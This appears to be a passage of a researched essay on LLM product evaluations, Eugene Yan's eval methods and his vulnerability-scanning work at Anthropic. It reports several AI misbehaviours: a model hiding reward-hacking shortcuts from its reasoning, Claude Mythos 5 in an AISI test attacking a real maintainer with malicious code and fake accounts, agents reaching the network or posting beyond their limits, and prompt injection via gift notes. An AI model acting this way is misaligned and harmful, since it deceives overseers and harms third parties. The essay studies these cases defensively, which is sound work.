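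That option is the most popular one in Yaron's survey, at 61%, but it is hard to interpret because it covers both a quick glance before launch and the patient labelling that Yan's method starts with. The 27% who have a fixed test set are a better guide to how many teams do something like what Yan recommends. They are a minority even though the sample should favour the practice, since the respondents follow AI engineering closely enough to fill in a survey about it. LangChain's sample is skewed the same way, because LangChain sells eval tools and 63% of its respondents work in technology.

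None of these surveys can show how much the practice has grown, because they asked different people different questions and there is no comparable survey from before 2024. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier study at Microsoft found that 36.3% of teams had proper evaluation mechanisms and that 76.6% of the effort went into manual testing. But Microsoft is a poor baseline for a sample in which about 68% work at organisations with fewer than 100 people. The published results also don't include where respondents learned to test, so they can't separate Yan's readers from other respondents.

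### Other reasons to start testing

Engineers had plenty of other reasons to take up evals. One was that the idea was old. In the keynote, Frye traced the cycle of measuring and improving from language models back to machine learning operations, then to the DevOps movement in software, the "lean startup" school of business, and Toyota's factories.

AI companies were teaching the practice too. *Evaluating Deep Agents using LangSmith on AWS* (Singh, 2026) sets out five ways to evaluate agents and cites LangChain's own work and Anthropic's January 2026 guide as its sources. The guide came too late to explain the interest in 2024, but it may explain a fair amount of what engineers have done since. Others made the case for evaluation to broad audiences. *We Need Better Evals for LLM Applications*, a letter from the online education company deeplearning.ai, describes LLM judges as better than nothing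 but sometimes too noisy to show whether a change has helped.

Companies that sell eval tools had an interest in promoting evals. By March 2024, Husain was warning about vendors whose products supposedly removed the need for anyone to look at the data. Vendors could also point to alarming failures. *The State of AI Evaluations in 2026* (Wells, 2026), written for the eval company Galileo, opens with a coding agent that wiped a production database during a code freeze, and cites a rise in recorded AI incidents from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024. The report is marketing, and more incidents are to be expected as more people use AI. Still, a manager who has read about the database can see why testing matters without reading a blog post about it.

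The most obvious cause may be that the products didn't work well enough. A third of LangChain's respondents named quality as the main thing keeping their agents out of production, and a team in that position will look for a way to measure quality no matter who is writing about it. Yan's influence is easier to see in how some teams measured it. The firm evidence for that is the LangSmith feature and the R documentation, where other people name Yan as a source. The six-author guide probably reached more engineers than either, but nobody can tell how much of its effect was due to Yan.

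### When evals become a dashboard

By the time evals became popular, some of their advocates had come to dislike the word. O'Reilly's *Evals Are Not All You Need* describes how a term that was "barely known" in early 2025 suddenly became fashionable. "Barely known" is an exaggeration, given the 2024 keynote, but the description fits with interest having spread well beyond the keynote's audience. The article criticizes many, perhaps most, of the newcomers for thinking that evals are a set of LLM judges feeding a dashboard, and for expecting the dashboard to fix their product.

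The writers want teams to keep evaluating a product for as long as it exists. A team tests before launch, monitors real use, and turns new failures into tests. Testing before launch can't be enough, because users will ask for things nobody thought of. A support bot that handles 5,000 conversations a day and gets 95% of them right still fails 250 times a day, and the team has to decide which conversations to read. Tests also become less useful over time, so the writers suggest running a test less often or dropping it once it has passed every time for months.

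Yaron's figures give the complaint some support. If 41% of respondents use a judge and only 27% have a fixed test set, at least 14% use a judge without one, which is about a third of those with a judge. Some of them may compare the judge with human grades in another way, but probably not all do.

Yan agrees with the main point and made it earlier. The full title of the April 2025 post is "An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product—Fixing Your Process Will", and Yan's one-line summary lists the scientific method, eval-driven development and monitoring. In the AlignEval post, Yan also criticizes ready-made eval products for pushing generic criteria, such as helpfulness, that ignore the specifics of a product and its data. They differ on some details. The O'Reilly piece recommends that a team start from "product intuition" and write down good answers, measures and grading rules before launch, and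 its sample rubric has three grades. Yan prefers that people first label real outputs as pass or fail.

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, mostly outside companies with a dedicated evaluation team, and found that some had collected plenty of results but couldn't act on them. If the shop's assistant starts giving wrong delivery dates, the pass rate will drop, but the fault could be in the prompt, the record the software fetched, or the model. The researchers also defend the vibe check as a sensible response to unpredictable outputs. They want to help teams make it more systematic, whereas Yan, in his April post, wanted to replace it with measurement.

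## Product evals, safety questions and Yan's work at Anthropic

A team that follows Yan's method carefully can estimate how often its product makes known mistakes in typical use. Even a very high pass rate doesn't show that the product is safe, because serious harm can also come from a failure too rare to appear in the sample, from someone trying to cause a failure, or from a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

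This argument is a general criticism of judging a system by its behaviour in tests, and it applies to product evals as a whole, not just to Yan's method. It also applies to people. A driving test, for example, is unlikely to reveal that someone drives drunk, because people avoid doing so in front of an examiner.

The shop's eval checks only whether a summary matches the order record. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) illustrates how much more a safety evaluation has to cover. It has separate parts on misuse (including weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation), how well the safeguards withstand attempts to break them, loss of control, and alignment, which is whether a model's own aims and conduct match what its developers intend. The part on weapons has a heading about models that notice a test and underperform on purpose.

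### No failures in 400 tests

Suppose the shop samples 400 summaries, has people read them all, and finds no errors. The textbook formula behind Yan's confidence intervals is no use for a clean sample, but the shop can work out the highest failure rate that could plausibly have produced one. If each summary fails independently with probability p, the chance that all 400 are fine is (1 − p)^400. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.75%:

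(1 − p)^400 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/400) ≈ 0.0075

The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of clean samples, gives nearly the same answer (3/400 = 0.75%). The shop can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.75%, which could still mean up to 7,500 failures per million uses.

Whether that is good enough depends on the failure. Giving 7,500 customers the wrong delivery date would annoy them, but printing another customer's address would be a serious privacy breach. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the shop would need about three million clean summaries, far more than people could read. The judge from the worked example wouldn't help much, because it would raise about 257,000 false alarms on that many summaries and still miss a fifth of the real failures.

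A failure that happens once in 100,000 summaries has only a 0.4% chance of appearing in a sample of 400, but the shop should expect ten in a million summaries. Even these figures are optimistic, because they depend on the sample resembling the product's future use. Four hundred orders from a quiet week in March might include no returns or split deliveries, and might look nothing like orders from the week before Christmas.

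Attackers make the sample even less representative because they choose their inputs. Someone might write instructions to the assistant in an order's gift note, hoping the model will follow them. Engineers call this prompt injection, and a random sample of past orders probably contains no examples. Attackers can also keep trying. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark of such attacks, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 was roughly 0.1% for a single attempt but 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses.

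The shop should add hostile gift notes to its eval, but for the worst outcomes, prevention is better than measuring how rare they are. If the software around the model fetches only the current customer's record, the assistant can't reveal anyone else's address, whatever instructions the note contains.

### Two cases from 2026

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs that a model is cheating at its task. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached this written reasoning. Words related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the run, according to a passage from the safety report quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Tracking only those words would have suggested that the problem had shrunk by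 more than half.

But signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the signs in the solutions track the real number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the omissions. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model.

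A product team could make a milder version of this mistake if its judge graded the assistant's explanation of a summary instead of the summary. Yan's recipe avoids that by testing outputs against labels. The pressure is also much weaker when an engineer rewrites a prompt than when training changes the model. Still, a team that keeps changing a product until one number improves should occasionally check in some other way that the problem is gone.

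The UK's AI Security Institute published a more alarming case in October 2026, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. In a test that July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against cyberattacks were off. The institute says no harm resulted.

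The institute then replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although the same model, asked separately, often said that such an attack would be harmful. An eval that only asked the model about right and wrong could have given it a good score. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the lower attack rate could reflect either better behaviour or better recognition of tests.

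Product evals have one advantage here, because a real, recent order gives a model little reason to suspect a test. But an order also gives the model no opportunity to attack anyone, so good behaviour on orders is weak evidence of how it would behave with internet access and a reason to misbehave. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) acknowledges that developers can't yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended.

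### A defence of product evals

Yan designed the product eval recipe to catch the failures that make users stop trusting a product, not to settle such questions. Many of the harms that products cause are of this ordinary kind. Suppose a clinic uses a model to summarise patients' notes, and 1% of the summaries give the wrong dose of a drug. A random sample of 400 summaries, which would reveal almost nothing about a one-in-100,000 failure, has a 98% chance of including at least one of these errors. Whoever reads the sample still has to check the doses to find it.

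This is a good defence of product evals, but it doesn't justify citing a pass rate as proof of safety. A product team also can't leave everything else to the model's developer. Google can test whether Gemini helps people make weapons, but not what happens when a particular shop connects Gemini to its order system and lets it issue refunds. Somebody at the shop has to try to make that combination do harm, which takes different tests from those in Yan's recipe.

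### Finding and fixing flaws in software

Yan's published work at Anthropic concerns software security, which is closer to safety than the quality of order summaries is. It uses models to find flaws in code before attackers do. In the 2026 talk on securing source code, Yan reduced the lessons from dozens of organisations to six steps. In the first two, which are preparation, a team writes a threat model, a document setting out what needs protecting and whom the system trusts, and builds an isolated copy of the software where agents can test suspected flaws without damaging anything real.

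The other four steps form a loop. One agent searches the code broadly and reports whatever looks suspicious. A second agent, which can't see the first one's reasoning, assumes the report is wrong and tries to reproduce the flaw in the isolated copy. The team then removes duplicates and ranks the confirmed flaws by how much damage they could do and how easily an attacker could reach them. Finally, an agent writes a patch. Before a person approves the patch, the original demonstration of the flaw must stop working, the existing tests must still pass, and a fresh agent must attack the patched code.

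The design is familiar from Yan's posts on evals. The search aims for recall and the independent check for precision, and Yan told the audience that the process looks like a machine learning pipeline "if you squint". Yan keeps the two steps separate because an agent that does both may filter its own findings and drop real flaws. Anthropic's staff had made the mistake of combining them, according to traeai's *使用大语言模型保障源代码安全*, a repost of the Anthropic guide that accompanies the talk.

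Across the teams Anthropic worked with, adding a sceptical second agent roughly halved the share of findings that nobody could exploit. Requiring that agent to reproduce each flaw brought false positives close to zero. A reproduced flaw is stronger evidence than a verdict from the shop's judge, because anyone can rerun a working demonstration, while the judge's verdict on a summary is an opinion that the team has to compare with people's opinions. But requiring reproduction lowers recall, because the agent can fail to reproduce a real flaw.

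Reproducing a flaw doesn't settle whether it matters, though. One team in traeai's copy of the guide had a 40% false positive rate even though its agents had shown that the flaws were exploitable. The developers who owned the code rejected those findings because they fell outside the project's threat model. Yan's talk includes a similar disagreement about a made-up order service. An agent rates a flaw as high impact and highly likely to be exploited, but a human reviewer lowers the likelihood because a firewall blocks that kind of attack and the service isn't exposed to the internet. Yan adds both facts to the threat model so that the next scan can take them into account. Labellers do the same work when they find they disagree about what counts as a bad summary.

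### How often the findings are right

In the talk, Yan says "several teams" found that a well-documented threat model raises the share of true positives to 90%. In the guide, the figure comes from one team, which noticed that the model did best on the team's well-documented systems. There was no controlled comparison, and well-documented systems may differ from the others in ways that also make flaws easier to judge.

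Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects provides much more data. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May 2026 the Claude Mythos Preview model had found 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed 1,587 as real, including 1,094 as high or critical. Precision was therefore about 91% if any real flaw counts, but 62% if only high or critical flaws count. The 91% is unrelated to the one team's 90%. Anthropic projected that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would prove high or critical, assuming that the findings still awaiting review resemble those already assessed.

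Recall can't be calculated from these figures, because nobody knows how many flaws the projects contain. One way to measure it is to plant flaws and count how many the agent finds. *The vulnerability detection agent*, an April tutorial (Yan, 2026), includes a practice program of about 45 lines with three planted bugs. The model described all three in its draft threat model, before the main search began. Yan included the program so that readers could try the process safely. It would be a poor test of recall, because three bugs are far too few and planted bugs have the same weakness as the invented defects that Yan avoids when tuning a judge. The model also noted in its draft that the program might be a test, although Yan's instructions had more or less told it so.

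Patching security flaws is now slower than finding them. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox releases in April 2026, up from about 20 a month in 2025. By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws from its own scanning to the software's maintainers, and it knew of patches for only 97. Many patches were not yet due, since maintainers usually get 90 days, but some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

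Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard with newer totals. By 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for 629, so the patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without an outside check, and some of those may be false alarms. It regards the number of patches as a slower but more reliable measure than the security firms' verdicts. Yan warns in the talk that human attention doesn't scale. He says a company can pay for more scanning, but engineers who receive every minor flaw will stop trusting the reports.

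### What these checks leave out

Yan's work at Anthropic does contribute to safety, in the sense that fixing flaws makes software safer against attackers, whichever model they use. That was a large part of Anthropic's reason for the project. In May it said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models as capable as Mythos Preview, and it had not released the model to the public.

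The loop doesn't test whether the model is aligned. Every check applies to a reported flaw or a proposed patch, and a badly aligned model could pass them all by doing good work whenever it expected somebody to look. It could also leave a serious flaw out of its report. The independent check would miss the omission, because it starts from what the first agent reports, and nobody has a full list of the flaws to compare with. There is no evidence that Claude has done this during these scans, but no level of precision can rule it out. The tests in Yan's June 2026 survey of cybersecurity evals come closer to a safety evaluation, but they measure a model's skill at attacks, which doesn't show whether it would carry one out unprompted.

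Anthropic treats the agents' own behaviour as a risk. traeai's copy of the guide describes a team that told a model it had no network access, but the model found that it could download from GitHub. Another team's agent replied to a GitHub issue during a scan. Anthropic considers neither action malicious and recommends enforcing limits through code and configuration, which protects a team whether the agent is confused or hostile.

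In May 2026, Yan had set out a more general rule for working with agents in *How to Work and Compound with AI*: "You can't delegate what you can't verify". The person handing over a large task must therefore first define what success means and how to measure it. Yan arranges the checks as a ladder, with automatic checks that take few resources to run, such as code formatters, at the bottom and tests, evals and reviews by language models higher up. Yan tries to catch each error as low on the ladder as possible.

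The rule is sound, but it is hard to follow completely. The team whose agent replied to the GitHub issue could have checked every flaw in the finished report without learning of the reply. For long tasks, Yan has a second model compare the first one's recent transcript with the original instructions. It looks for errors in the work and, less often, for signs that the first model has misunderstood the task. This would probably catch a stray reply on GitHub, but it is less dependable against a model that leaves things out of its written reasoning, as Google's did, although the transcript also records the agent's actions. Yan recommends it for sessions that drift as errors build up, and doesn't claim that it would catch deception.

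Yan's home page mentions "safe, reliable AI systems" as an aim, which doesn't imply a position on alignment. The May post and the talk are both about getting dependable work out of models, and Yan doesn't say in either whether today's models are aligned or how dangerous they might become.
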